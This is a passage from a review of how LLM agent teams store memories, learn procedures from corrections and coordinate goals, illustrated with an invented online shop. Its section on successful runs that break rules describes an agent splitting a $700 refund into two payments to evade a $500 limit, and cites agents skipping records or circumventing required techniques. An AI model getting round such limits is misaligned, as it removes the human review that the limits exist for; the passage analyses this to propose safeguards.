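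The software applied this change of chair after the check on 20 problems, so the team adopted the revision that helped most without testing it first. On the document questions, the same rule put a weak agent in charge, and the team scored 15.1%, compared with 21.5% without competition. Extra coordination could also be wasteful. In one team that worked on large programs, conformity raised the number of calls from 80 to 107 per task, and the score dropped slightly.

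Hwang and colleagues emphasise that at least one of three arrangements beat evolution alone in 24 of the 27 settings. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the arrangements made no difference, the best of the three would beat a single alternative in about 20 settings by luck. Each team also evolved only once, so nobody knows whether a second attempt would have produced the same chair.

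A team that changes its rules after every task can also lose rules it still needs. *EvoTeam* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Meta-Team, an earlier system in which one team carries its rules from job to job. While diagnosing software faults, the team learned that the agent reading the files should report to the planner, which then gives the final answer. On the next job, writing software, this rule could end the work before any agent had written or tested the code. A shop would have the same problem if the agents that pay refunds picked up a rule meant for investigating complaints, such as "report what you found and close the ticket".

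EvoTeam prevents this by keeping a library of teams. For each task, a model picks a team whose description fits or creates a new one, and a chair recruits the members it needs. Rules about handing over work belong to the team, and only that team's tasks can change them, so the rule about closing tickets stays with the complaints team. Agents keep their individual skills, such as reading order records, when they join other teams.

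When the systems learned from one benchmark at a time, EvoTeam and Meta-Team scored almost the same on average, 58.9 and 58.3. When they learned from four benchmarks mixed together, EvoTeam scored 59.6 and Meta-Team fell to 55.6. A team that did not evolve scored 52.1. Separate rules therefore helped mainly when the work was varied, which is consistent with lessons from one kind of task interfering with another. EvoTeam also cost less per task than Meta-Team on the two tasks for which Cao and colleagues compare costs in the mixed setting.

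But when lessons are kept apart, a team may not see one that it needs. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which a supervising agent repeatedly reorganised a team that was writing a GPU kernel, a small program for graphics chips. The fourth team recommended the method that eventually worked, but only in its own report. The next three teams never used the advice because it was not in the notes that all teams shared. The supervisor then created a role for combining earlier findings and required every later team to read the result. Lindley and colleagues described a similar problem among people at Microsoft Research, whose decisions were buried in meeting transcripts.

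With the same number of tokens, the evolving team wrote a kernel that ran at 0.74 times the speed of one written by experts, while a single Claude Code agent's ran at 0.51 times. With a larger budget and more than 100 versions of the team, the team's kernel ran about 1.2 times as fast as the experts'. Cao and colleagues ran each set-up twice and report the better run. The supervisor could also measure every change by how fast the program ran, an advantage few office teams can offer.

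### When learned procedures make agents worse

Average success rates hide tasks that an agent could do without a memory but fails with one. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on the same computing tasks with no stored experience, with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and with a skill written from those same runs. On average, agents succeeded in 59.1% of cases with no stored experience. The records lowered this to 55.9%, and the skill raised it to 61.9%.

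Records of old runs and skills failed in different ways. The records include dead ends and failed attempts, and agents that received them ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, versus 1.7% for agents without them. A skill leaves out most of that material, but in 10.0% of cases with a skill, the agent misapplied or ignored its advice, often because it missed a condition or assumed something that was no longer true.

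Whether the skill was written from successful or failed runs mattered even more. With Codex on one set of command-line tasks, a skill written from five successful runs raised success from 59% to 75%, while one written from five failed runs lowered it to 52%. Skills written only from failures did worse than no skill in all six combinations of agent and test. A mixture could still be useful if the runs were labeled as successes or failures for the model writing the skill. With Gemini on the same tasks, a skill written from three successes and two failures led to 75% success with these labels and 40% without them. Storing past work without recording whether it succeeded may therefore be worse for a team than storing none.

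To study how memory causes failures, Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without it. A model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. In 70 of these cases the lesson was wrong, in 41 it did not apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused a valid lesson, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. The remaining failures had no visible link to memory, and some were probably due to chance.

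Wrong lessons arise because a run of dozens of actions is marked only as a success or failure, so the model that writes the lesson has to guess which actions mattered. According to one stored rule in ALFWorld, a task with a lamp was finished once the object lay beside the lit lamp. The run that produced the rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule, so it followed the rule and failed.

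To address this, Lee and colleagues propose keeping the evidence behind each lesson. Their system, WikiTrace, writes up to three short lessons from each run and links each one to the full record and a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. The agent starts each new task with all the lessons in its context window. Its instructions are to open the evidence when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or contradicts another lesson, and again whenever an action fails. For example, if the shop's agent had stored the lesson that late parcels get a refund without a voucher, the full record might show that the customer in that run had already turned down a voucher.

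The average score over the eight sets of tasks was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the evidence attached. Lee and colleagues also reran the agent without memory on the tasks it usually solved that way, and it failed 9.7% of them. It failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the evidence, so the lessons prevented more failures on these tasks than they caused. Opening the evidence made each task cost 17% more than using the lessons alone.

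Memory helped least in the part of this study closest to a support team's work, where agents served simulated customers of an online shop. The agent scored 86.8 without memory. The lessons alone and three older methods, including Agent Workflow Memory, all scored between 82.5 and 86.4. WikiTrace scored 88.2, but scores varied between trials by more than this 1.4-point gain. The agent already did well with the shop's tools, so it may have had little to learn from past conversations.

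Lee and colleagues seem to disagree with Jiang and colleagues about failed runs, but the two groups use different kinds of memory. In two of Lee and colleagues' simulated worlds, lessons from failures alone produced better scores than lessons from successes alone. A skill gives the agent a procedure to follow, and five failed runs contain no complete procedure that worked. WikiTrace keeps lessons separate and marks each with the outcome of its run, so the agent can treat a lesson from a failure as a warning. Even then, lessons from failures did more damage when the agent could not check them.

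### Successful runs that break the team's rules

These methods depend on judging whether a run succeeded, usually by its result, though a team also cares how the agent produced it. In Agent Workflow Memory, a model judges whether the agent did what the user asked. Memp uses the benchmark's score. In the LEGOMem study, a program checks whether the right entry is in the spreadsheet or the right email was sent.

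Suppose a customer of the online shop is owed $700, but the agent's refund limit is $500, so it sends two refunds of $350. The customer is happy, the order shows as refunded, and the judging model marks the task as successful. The method then stores a new routine: if {amount} is above the limit, pay it in parts that are below the limit. The shop would not accept this, because the limit exists so that the refunds lead sees large refunds before the money goes out. But a software check that looks at each payment separately would allow both. The agent's routine is now to split every large refund, and the better it is at reusing its experience, the more reliably it will repeat the mistake.

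A stored procedure can be wrong even when the agent behaved well. If the refunds lead approves an $800 refund in a meeting and a colleague then asks the agent to pay it, the record contains only the request and the payment. A procedure made from that record would leave out the approval.

None of these studies measured how often this happens in a real team, but some evidence suggests that it would happen. In some runs of the SKILDER experiment, agents offered an extension without recording it, and a judge that read only the conversation might well have passed those runs. In the kernel project, an early agent gave up on a difficult technique that its instructions required and switched to easier code. The supervisor added an agent to enforce the requirement and later blocked an attempt to get around it. Lee and colleagues cite work by Zhao and colleagues in which agents behaved less safely after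 reusing experience from harmless tasks.

The difficulty remains even when programmers have tests to judge their agents' work. Zhou, Hu and colleagues point out in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) that a passing test checks only selected behaviour, and that an agent can draw too general a lesson from a successful repair.

Linking lessons to evidence doesn't solve this problem. If the shop's agent looked up the run from which it learned its routine for large refunds, it would find that two payments of $350 had worked. The record contains no sign that the team would object.

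A team can instead judge the steps as well as the result. Before the harness stores a procedure, a program could search the run for known violations, such as two refunds on one order or a large payment without a recorded approval. To catch violations nobody anticipated, a person who knows the team's rules has to read the procedure before the agent uses it, or correct the agent afterward. A three-line procedure takes little effort to read, and one reading covers every later use.

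The team can save human review for procedures that involve paying out money, promising something to a customer or changing a record. It can let the agent learn a procedure from its own runs when almost any method that works is acceptable. Examples in the shop would be finding the delivery date or attaching a receipt to a ticket. These are comparable to setting up software, where Jiang and colleagues found that skills were especially good at preventing failures, which fell from 5.3% of cases to 0.2%.

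## Learning from corrections and sharing them across a team

When people correct an agent, they often state a rule that nobody had thought to write down. But they word the correction for the case in front of them and usually give it to one agent in one conversation. The correction helps the team later only if someone turns it into a rule that covers the right range of cases and colleagues' agents receive it too.

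### From one remark to a rule

Suppose the online shop really does deliver a funeral wreath a day late. The support agent follows its skill and offers the customer a voucher. Ben, a support worker who is following the conversation, writes to the agent, "Don't offer her a voucher, just refund it." The agent pays the refund. Before the harness saves anything from this, a person or a program has to settle six things:

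1. **What Ben said.** His words concern one customer, and "her" and "it" will mean nothing in a later session.
2. **What rule he had in mind.** Ben presumably finds a voucher tactless when the flowers have missed the funeral, but he didn't give a reason.
3. **Whom the rule applies to.** It could be Ben's own preference, the support team's practice or a policy for the whole company.
4. **Who may set it.** Ben may decide this case, but the refunds lead is in charge of the voucher step, so a lasting exception probably needs the lead's approval.
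5. **Where to store it.** A note in Ben's private agent memory is easy to add, but his colleagues' agents won't read it. A line in the team's refund skill would reach all of them.
6. **When to recall it.** The agent needs the rule before it offers a voucher, and has no use for it when a customer has forgotten a password.

Ben's sentence fits several rules, which lead to different results in later cases:

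| Rule the agent stores | Another late wreath | Late birthday cake | Late phone charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: no vouchers for late wreaths | Refund | Voucher first (wrong) | Voucher first |
| Too wide: no vouchers for late parcels | Refund | Refund | Refund (wrong) |
| What Ben meant: no voucher if the parcel missed its occasion | Refund | Refund | Voucher first |

If the rule is too narrow, Ben has to repeat himself when the cake arrives late, which is annoying but shows him the problem. A rule that is too wide may last much longer, because the shop stops offering vouchers for late parcels and no customer complains about getting money instead. The agent could avoid both mistakes by asking Ben whether the rule also applies to a birthday cake, and Ben could help by giving his reason.

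Models that learn from corrections through training also apply them too widely. *RLVF* (2024) found that existing methods that were better at teaching a model to follow a piece of feedback also made it follow that feedback more often where it didn't apply. The paper's own training method greatly reduced this problem, though the model followed the feedback slightly less where it did apply. A team that stores a correction as text can at least read it and narrow its scope.

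Code review can help decide who may set a rule, because an accepted review comment usually has the agreement of at least two people. Zhou and colleagues describe a system that turns accepted comments into standing instructions and a checklist for the agent to go through before submitting its work. They caution that the evidence comes from a few sessions without a controlled comparison.

### Getting the agent to act on a correction

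*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that automates some of these steps for coding agents. A background model checks each user message for a correction that should last. It uses the recent conversation to interpret the correction, then records the requested behaviour with its scope, conditions and exceptions. It compares the new rule with the existing ones and may revise or replace one of them instead of adding another. If the meaning or scope is still unclear, the rule stays inactive.

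TellOnce also tries to write a check for each rule. It makes up examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and a separate model call has to label them correctly without seeing the answers. If the check passes, the software can use it to block an action or send a reply back for revision. In the shop, the check could hold back a voucher offer to a customer who has mentioned a funeral.

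Checks are useful because agents often break rules they have in front of them. From 32 long coding sessions, the researchers built 19 tasks with 29 checks on users' preferences, such as deleting temporary files. This is how often six models complied, on average:

| What the agent received | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No past preferences | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
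| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions and checks | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules for the agent made no real difference, but adding conditions and checks did. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it.

In a further test, simulated users corrected the agents during practice tasks and then gave no feedback on new ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, TellOnce reduced violations from 100% without memory to 39.2% on one benchmark, and from 56.2% to 12.6% on a set of travel-planning tasks. The agents completed the tasks about as well as before. TellOnce's advantage over other memory systems varied; on the travel tasks, one called PGMem also reduced violations to 15.6%. Each agent had only one user, who had the final say, so the test didn't address whether Ben may change a rule for his colleagues.

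### PolicyBank: correcting the reading of a written policy

Ben's correction contradicts the shop's own skill, which has the agent offer a voucher first. An agent that treats the written policy as always right can't learn much from him. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separates the specified policy, which is what the text allows, from the required policy, which is what the organisation wants. A policy gap is a situation where the two differ on an action. The bereaved customer's case is one, because an agent that offers a voucher follows its instructions but does something the shop doesn't want.

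The researchers found their gaps in τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Some of its expected answers contradict its written policies. Others have treated these contradictions as errors and corrected the answers. Choi and colleagues instead kept the answers as the true requirements and treated the policies as badly worded. They identified four gaps of three kinds:

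- **A list that should be read as examples.** The airline's travel insurance gives a refund for "health or weather reasons", but the expected answers also allow one after a job loss.
- **A missing exception.** The shop exchanges items only for a different option, such as another colour, but a customer whose chair arrives broken should get the same chair again. The airline forbids changes of destination, but should let a passenger switch between two New York airports.
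- **A false condition.** The airline compensates eligible passengers for a delay if they want to change or cancel their booking, though it should also compensate those who keep it.

PolicyBank begins by dividing the written policy into entries, one for each thing a tool can do, such as cancelling an insured booking. An entry lists when it applies, what the agent must check, who is eligible and what to do. It also has a field for how the intended meaning differs from the wording. The system then refines the entries in a loop:

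1. During a conversation, the agent looks up the entries it needs, and can do so again when the customer changes the subject.
2. Afterwards, a tester marks the result as right or wrong and states what the agent should have done.
3. A separate model, called the Policy Agent, reads the conversation and the feedback. It adds an entry, revises one or leaves them all alone.
4. The agent uses the updated entries for the next task.

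One entry went wrong in the way that Ben's rule might. At first, the agent refused to cancel an insured booking because the customer's reason was neither health nor weather. After the tester's correction, the Policy Agent widened the entry. The agent passed similar tasks but also allowed a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused. The next revision kept the wider rule but limited it to unforeseen reasons. Even people who know what they want can find a rule's exact limits hard to put into words. The researchers word this one in two ways, with one version covering "legitimate unforeseen circumstances" and the other accepting any reason the customer states.

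To test whether a correction carried over, Choi and colleagues took the ten tasks with gaps and wrote three variants of each: a simpler one, one with a different customer or product, and one with added complications. The variants came straight after the original task. The comparison systems were Synapse, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, which stores written lessons from both successes and failures. The table shows how often the agent passed a variant:

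| Memory | Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | Shop, Gemini 3 Pro | Shop, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 30% | 31% | 47% |
| Synapse | 2% | 33% | 36% | 27% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 1% | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| ReasoningBank | 23% | 45% | 64% | 45% |
| PolicyBank | 74% | 72% | 83% | 78% |

Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory learn only from successful runs, so they discard the failures that reveal a gap. On τ-bench's original tasks, PolicyBank scored within two points of ReasoningBank and slightly above an agent with no memory, which suggests that the revised entries did little harm elsewhere. PolicyBank was less consistent than the table suggests, passing all four attempts at a variant in only 40% to 67% of cases, depending on the model and the business.

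The agent did much better when the tester explained what should have happened. For the airline with Gemini 3 Pro, it passed 31% of variants when the tester only marked results as right or wrong, 74% when the tester added this explanation, and 90% when a person supplied the clarified rule. PolicyBank's headline result of closing up to 82% of the gap to a human's clarification comes from this comparison, but the figure drops to about 55% if the agent has to pass four times out of four. For Ben, the practical advice is to add a sentence to each correction saying what the agent should have done and why.

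The test also favoured PolicyBank in some ways. The Policy Agent's instructions described the kinds of gap to look for, and one of their examples nearly matched the insurance gap, which accounts for 9 of the 21 airline variants. The test also covered only four gaps. Most importantly for a team, every correction came from a trusted tester who knew the right answer, whereas Ben could be mistaken, or a colleague could tell the agent the opposite.

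### Why a colleague's agent repeats the mistake

The day after Ben's correction, a customer writes to Ben's colleague Chloe about a wedding dress that came too late. Chloe's agent offers a voucher. If Ben's agent saved the correction at all, it probably saved it where only Ben's sessions can read it. The developers of mnemos, a shared memory for coding agents, point out that these agents often keep separate files on each person's computer. Systems that store everything centrally can have the same problem. According to *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), today's memory systems were designed for one person talking to one agent and use the person's identity mainly to keep each user's data apart.

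A shared store can solve this problem completely in a simple case. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project with two modules that did the same job. The team had approved one, but the code did not show which. Agents in later sessions repeated the mistake in every trial when they could not read the record of that decision, and in no trial when they could. This held for both a leading model and a small one, with five trials each.

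Real teams discuss many decisions at once and change their minds. *GroupMemBench* tests memory on long, computer-generated group chats in four industries, with questions whose answers can depend on who is asking. The best memory system, Hindsight, answered 46.0% of the questions correctly. BM25, a keyword-ranking method from the 1990s, reached 43.2% by searching the unprocessed messages and beat the other four memory systems. On questions about decisions that had changed, the best system got 27.1% right and Mem0 got 4.7%, because Mem0 had stored new statements alongside obsolete ones.

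Yang and colleagues explain that these systems compress a chat into separate facts and lose track of who said what in reply to whom. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that an ordinary retrieval system had failed to answer. They also used GPT-4o mini, a small older model, to write the memories, which may have hurt the memory systems but not the keyword search. Still, a team has good reason to keep the original message and its author with every rule it extracts. If the team stores Ben's correction only as "no vouchers", nobody can later tell that he was talking about a funeral.

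### Tencent's Team Memory

In August 2026, the Chinese technology company Tencent released Team Memory, an open-source system for sharing such knowledge among people and agents. Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) describes four kinds of entry: chat memory organised from past conversations, a wiki made from documents that agents can query, a map of how the parts of a program depend on one another, and skills drawn from successful work, such as a troubleshooting session. At the start of a session, the user selects a team, an agent and a task, and the system supplies the entries that are relevant to the task and that the agent is allowed to use.

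In Tencent's Team Memory, each entry can be visible to its owner alone, the whole team, selected people, roles or agents, or one particular agent (Kerner, 2026, *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*). New entries are private by default, so in the shop, Ben's correction would stay with him until he or somebody else shared it. This protects remarks he never meant for the team, but Chloe's agent will still offer the wedding customer a voucher if nobody shares the correction.

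Within hours of the launch, software developers objected that shared memory also spreads mistakes. One, Blake Murphy, wrote that "a wrong fact written once now propagates to every teammate's agent". Another asked which memory takes precedence when two colleagues' agents record contradictory facts about the same part of a program. Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation about how to correct or expire a fact that other agents have already used, or how to settle such a contradiction.

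The closest thing to a reply is Tencent Cloud's announcement six days later. It emphasises that every entry can have an owner, a version, a status and a usage history, and that people can review a skill before sharing it. If the shop found that "no vouchers for late parcels" was wrong, the usage history might show which agents had relied on it, and the owner would know it was their job to fix it. But somebody would have to notice the mistake first, and the announcement does not explain what happens when two entries conflict.

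The objection also overlooks that sharing makes wrong rules easier to correct. If ten agents with separate memories have each picked up the same wrong rule, somebody has to correct it ten times, whereas one correction to a shared entry is enough for later sessions. Sharing therefore makes more sense for rules that a knowledgeable person has reviewed than for an agent's unreviewed notes. Shared memory also needs protection against false entries planted by an attacker. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) mentions this danger for saved memory in general.

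### Scope and permission

A team has to decide who each rule applies to. Ben's preference for short summaries belongs in his private memory, the exception for missed occasions belongs to the support team, and a legal ban on certain refunds belongs to the whole company. Some tools ask people to make this choice. *MemoSync* (2026), based on a study with 12 developers, gives each memory a personal, project or session scope, and lets both the developer and the agent edit it. *AIM* (2026) instead has a model decide whether a memory is private or shared. This saves people from labelling memories themselves, but if the model mislabels one, a colleague could see something said in confidence.

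The right to read an entry should also be separate from the right to change it. Every agent on the support team needs to read the voucher rule, but the shop may want only the refunds lead to approve a new version. Ben could still propose one and, if the lead allows it, his own agent could follow it on his cases while it awaits approval.

*GateMem* (2026) tested whether agents keep to reading permissions. It has 91 long stories set in hospitals, offices, schools and households, with an average of 13 people sharing one assistant. At 2,218 points in these stories, somebody asks the assistant a question. Some people are entitled to the answer, some are not, and some ask about information that the assistant was told to forget. These are the office results with GPT-5.4:

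| How the assistant remembers | Useful answers to permitted questions | Access violations | Failures to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Search that takes account of permissions | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
| Mem0 | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

No method did well on all three measures. Mem0 had the fewest access violations here, but gave useful answers to fewer than half of the permitted questions. The assistant with the whole history recalled almost everything, but failed to protect restricted information in a third of the tests. It would be safer for ordinary software to check permissions before an entry reaches the context window, since a model can't reveal text it never received. That works for whole entries, but not for a shared entry that contains one confidential sentence.

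Sharing more information can cause problems even when none of it is secret. *CoMemBench* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gave agents in 800 multi-step workflows a record that didn't apply to their step, such as a replaced version or another branch's result. Broader access gave agents more of the information they needed but could also make them worse at ignoring what didn't apply. For example, the support team's exception for missed occasions might confuse an agent that buys stock from suppliers.

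### When two people give opposite instructions

Suppose Chloe tells the agent to always offer a voucher first, because the shop needs repeat customers. The shared memory now contains both her instruction and Ben's. The people who worked with Google's Team Agent never decided who could overrule whom, and an agent with both instructions may follow one over the other without anyone having chosen which should take priority.

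Laddha and colleagues studied such conflicts with 14 open-weight models. They gave each model incompatible instructions, for example about how to name the fields in a file, and varied where the instructions appeared. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions were in separate messages, they followed the earlier one in only 23% to 63% of such replies. At most 2.9% of replies flagged the conflict or hedged. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest that the order in which a harness loads Ben's and Chloe's notes could decide who gets a voucher, without Ben or Chloe finding out.

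Telling a model who has authority helps, but not enough to make it reliable. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on requests from several users with different levels of authority. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the instructions correctly in 94.2% of cases when the users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't, while GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. More levels appear to make the task much harder. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used up to 12 levels of authority, and leading models got only about 40% of the tasks right.

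Rank is also a poor guide to who should decide. The study of multi-user agents recommends setting authority through an explicit policy that people can inspect, based on factors such as ownership and delegation. It also recommends letting users contest the agent's decisions. In the shop, a vice-president outranks the refunds lead, but the agent shouldn't change the voucher rule because of a passing remark from the vice-president.

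A team can avoid many of these conflicts by settling them before an agent needs the answer. *LatticeMind* (2026) resolves contradictions when an agent writes to the shared memory and gives each entry an explicit status, so that the next agent finds a decision instead of two opposing claims. When Chloe's instruction arrives, such a system could find Ben's, mark the new one as disputed and send both to the refunds lead. The resulting entry might look like this:

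```
Rule: If a late parcel missed the occasion it was for, refund it
      without offering a voucher. Otherwise offer the voucher first.
Reason: Vouchers bring customers back, but are tactless after a funeral.
Applies to: support team
Proposed by: Ben, 3 November, late wreath
Objection: Chloe, 5 November, wants a voucher offer every time
Approved by: refunds lead, 6 November
Status: in force; review in May
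```

The entry supplies the details missing from Ben's remark, and a colleague who disagrees can see whom to ask. Some differences don't need such a decision. If Ben likes short summaries and Chloe likes long ones, the system should keep both preferences and apply each to the person who stated it. If it instead replaced the older preference with the newer one, Ben would start receiving long summaries because Chloe had asked for them.

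## Communicating goals and changes of goal

The goal of the voucher rule is to bring customers back to the shop. If the shop's priorities change, somebody has to tell everyone still working towards the old goal, including the software agents. In the early 1990s, researchers formally defined team members' obligations to one another when a goal changes, and programmers built those obligations into software agents long before agents could run on language models.

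### Joint goals and the duty to tell

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque explained teamwork by comparing ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by obeying signs, but only the convoy is a team, because its drivers have a common goal and cooperate to reach it. A convoy driver who learns that the destination has changed can't simply turn off the road and leave the others to drive on.

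Their theory of joint intentions makes this duty exact. Its central idea is the joint persistent goal, which Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), writes as JPG(Θ, p, q). Θ is the team, p says that the team has completed its task, and q is a condition that makes the task worth doing. The team has this goal if three things are true:

1. The members mutually believe that p is false at present.
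2. They mutually know that they all want p to become true eventually.
3. They mutually believe that each of them will hold p as a "weak goal" until they mutually know that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. It becomes irrelevant if q is false.

Mutual belief is a form of common ground: everyone believes something and believes that the others believe it too. A weak goal, written WAG(μ, p, Θ, q) for a member μ, means that one of two things is true:

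- μ believes that p is false and wants it to become true; or
- μ has privately discovered that p is achieved, impossible or irrelevant, and has a commitment to make this the whole team's mutual belief.

The duty to tell teammates comes from the second possibility. Suppose the invented support team is sending an apology voucher to every customer whose parcel came late during a courier strike. Here, p is "every such customer has a voucher" and q is "the shop still wants to spend money on winning these customers back". Chloe hears in a meeting that the shop has ended the campaign because fraudsters were claiming vouchers, so q is now false. She can stop sending vouchers, but she still has to tell Ben and the agents. Until she does, Ben's agent will keep sending them, and nothing in its context window will indicate that this is wrong.

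A team also needs messages to adopt a joint goal. One member proposes the goal, and it becomes joint only once all the others have confirmed it.

### What SharedPlans add

Team members who share a goal can still get in each other's way. Ben and Chloe may both want to win back the same customers, but if Ben sends them vouchers while Chloe refunds them, the shop pays twice. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's theory of SharedPlans therefore also requires a team to agree on a recipe, the set of actions that together complete the task.

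In a full SharedPlan, a person or subgroup has a plan for carrying out each step of the recipe. The others must believe that a workable plan for the step exists, but they don't need its details. Chloe doesn't have to know how the finance system issues a voucher, as long as she knows that someone can issue it.

Teams seldom have a full plan. Usually, part of the recipe is still undecided or a step has nobody to do it. Grosz and Kraus deal with this through an attitude they call "intending that". Each member intends that the team complete the step, even if it is someone else's job, which gives them a reason to volunteer, ask a colleague to help, or pass on information. Joint intentions oblige Chloe to report that the campaign is over. SharedPlans also give her a reason to tell the colleague investigating the fraud which customers already have vouchers, if that colleague needs the list.

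### STEAM's helicopter pilots

Tambe used these ideas in software that flew simulated helicopters in military training exercises. The first version had hand-written coordination rules. For example, a scout that had checked the battle position would report to the helicopters waiting behind it. This worked for two or three pilots, but larger teams failed in ways nobody had foreseen. One scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another exercise, a commander broke off a fight and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. The developers could add a rule for each failure, but only after they had seen it happen.

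Tambe replaced these rules with STEAM, a general set of rules for teamwork that every pilot agent ran. It worked as follows:

1. **Agree on a team plan.** Before the team starts a plan, such as flying a route, the leader broadcasts it and each member confirms. If the team hasn't agreed within a time limit, the leader repeats the message.
2. **Record what the team believes.** Each agent keeps its own copy of the team's mutual beliefs, separate from what it alone knows.
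3. **Watch for the end of the plan.** Every plan has conditions under which it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. An agent that privately learns a fact matching one of them considers telling the team.
4. **Monitor the roles.** Some plans need every role, while others need at least one of several. One role may also depend on another.
5. **Repair the plan.** If a necessary role has nobody to fill it, the team replans together. An agent with the right abilities and no critical duties can volunteer, announce this to the team and drop its old role.

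The scouting plan needs scouts as well as helicopters that wait. If the only scout crashes, the agents can now infer that the plan has failed. If nobody can take over, they return to base as a team instead of waiting forever.

STEAM also uses ideas from SharedPlans to decide what a message should contain. A pilot that spots a tank on the route tells the others that the flight plan has ended and gives the tank's position and direction, which they need to evade it.

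### When a message is worth sending

Messages take up time and radio capacity, and in hostile territory they can put the team at risk. A STEAM agent therefore sends one only if silence would probably cost the team more:

**τ × C_mt > C_c**

τ is the probability that the teammates don't already know the fact, C_mt is the cost of the miscoordination that would follow, and C_c is the cost of the message. The rule comes from comparing expected results. If ending the plan properly is worth B to the team, sending the message yields B − C_c and staying silent yields B − τ × C_mt. B is the same in both, so the choice depends only on whether τ × C_mt is greater than C_c.

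Tambe used only the values low, medium and high, but the rule is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that telling the support team about the end of the voucher campaign costs $20 of everyone's time, and that the shop will lose $400 if somebody carries on sending vouchers:

| Chloe's situation | τ | τ × C_mt | C_c | Send the message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some colleagues may have missed the news | 0.30 | $120 | $20 | Yes |
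| All the people on the team were in the meeting | 0.02 | $8 | $20 | No |
| All the people were there, but Ben's agent has no record of the meeting | 1.00 | $400 | $20 | Yes |

STEAM estimated τ by assuming that teammates in the same place can see the same things. This is reasonable for helicopters with the same sensors, but not for an office team that includes software agents. Someone who sees that everyone is in the meeting room can assume that the people know what was said there, but not that the agents do.

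Sometimes it isn't clear whether the plan is really over. STEAM then adds δ, the probability that the event does end the plan, and C_n, the nuisance cost of a false alarm:

**δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n**

If Chloe has heard only a rumour, δ might be 0.5. Suppose τ is 0.3 and stopping the campaign by mistake would cost $100. The left side is 0.5 × 0.3 × $400 = $60, and the right side is $20 + 0.5 × $100 = $70, so she shouldn't announce that the campaign is over. But STEAM also lets her warn the team that the plan is under threat. A warning has no nuisance cost, though it brings less benefit because it is less definite. It is worth sending here if its vagueness costs the team less than $40 on average.

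### How STEAM performed and what people had to specify

Tambe tested the rule by running three versions of a four-pilot attack team under six conditions, including poor visibility and a higher penalty for sending messages. The balanced team followed the rule, the cautious team always sent a message, and the reckless team sent one only when the penalty for miscoordination was high.

The balanced team completed its mission under all six conditions, sending fewer messages when sending them had greater drawbacks and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team also completed every mission but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. With more than six pilots, its simulation could no longer run in real time. The reckless team got stuck on the way to the battle even under normal conditions, because its pilots didn't send a message that the others probably needed but that carried only a medium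 penalty if left unsent.

A team that communicates little can look efficient until something changes. In a separate transport mission, the reckless team did well with one or two messages, but it failed when the transport helicopters arrived late at the meeting point, while the balanced team still succeeded.

The system's own developer chose these few scenarios. Stronger evidence comes from about ten large training exercises, in which expert human pilots rated STEAM's pilots favourably. Almost all the failures of the hand-written version also disappeared in benchmark runs.

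STEAM's agents could reason about teamwork only because developers had specified the team's work beforehand. They wrote down each team plan, the conditions for starting and ending it, the roles and their dependencies, the facts that later steps would need, and the costs in the message rule. Only 283 of an attack pilot's 1,575 rules were STEAM's general rules. The developers reused all 283 for the transport pilots but only 110 for a simulated football team. STEAM's agents also couldn't negotiate, so if they disagreed about what to do next, they followed the leader.

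This made some changes easy. When the expert pilots asked that the company go round enemy vehicles instead of flying over them, the developers added the evasive manoeuvres and one condition under which the flight plan counted as impossible. The general rules then ensured that one pilot's sighting reached the others. But the agents couldn't have acted on a commander's typed order to "take fewer risks today", because no rule defined what that meant.

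### When the goal is a text file

An agent built on a language model can accept "take fewer risks today" as a goal, but this wording doesn't specify when the goal ends or who must be told if it does, and nobody has to confirm what it means. Lindley and colleagues studied what happens to such written goals as a project goes on. They call the problem one of "coordination continuity", meaning how well collaborators maintain a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. Each of their three cases shows a different way that collaborators can lose this continuity.

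Three members of the scientific team gave three different answers to their agent's question as part of a regular practice called a question loop. Before an analysis, the team often gathered around the session, debated the agent's questions and settled on answers, which went into a specification for the agent to carry out. The members described this as "plan, question, question, final plan, then go on".

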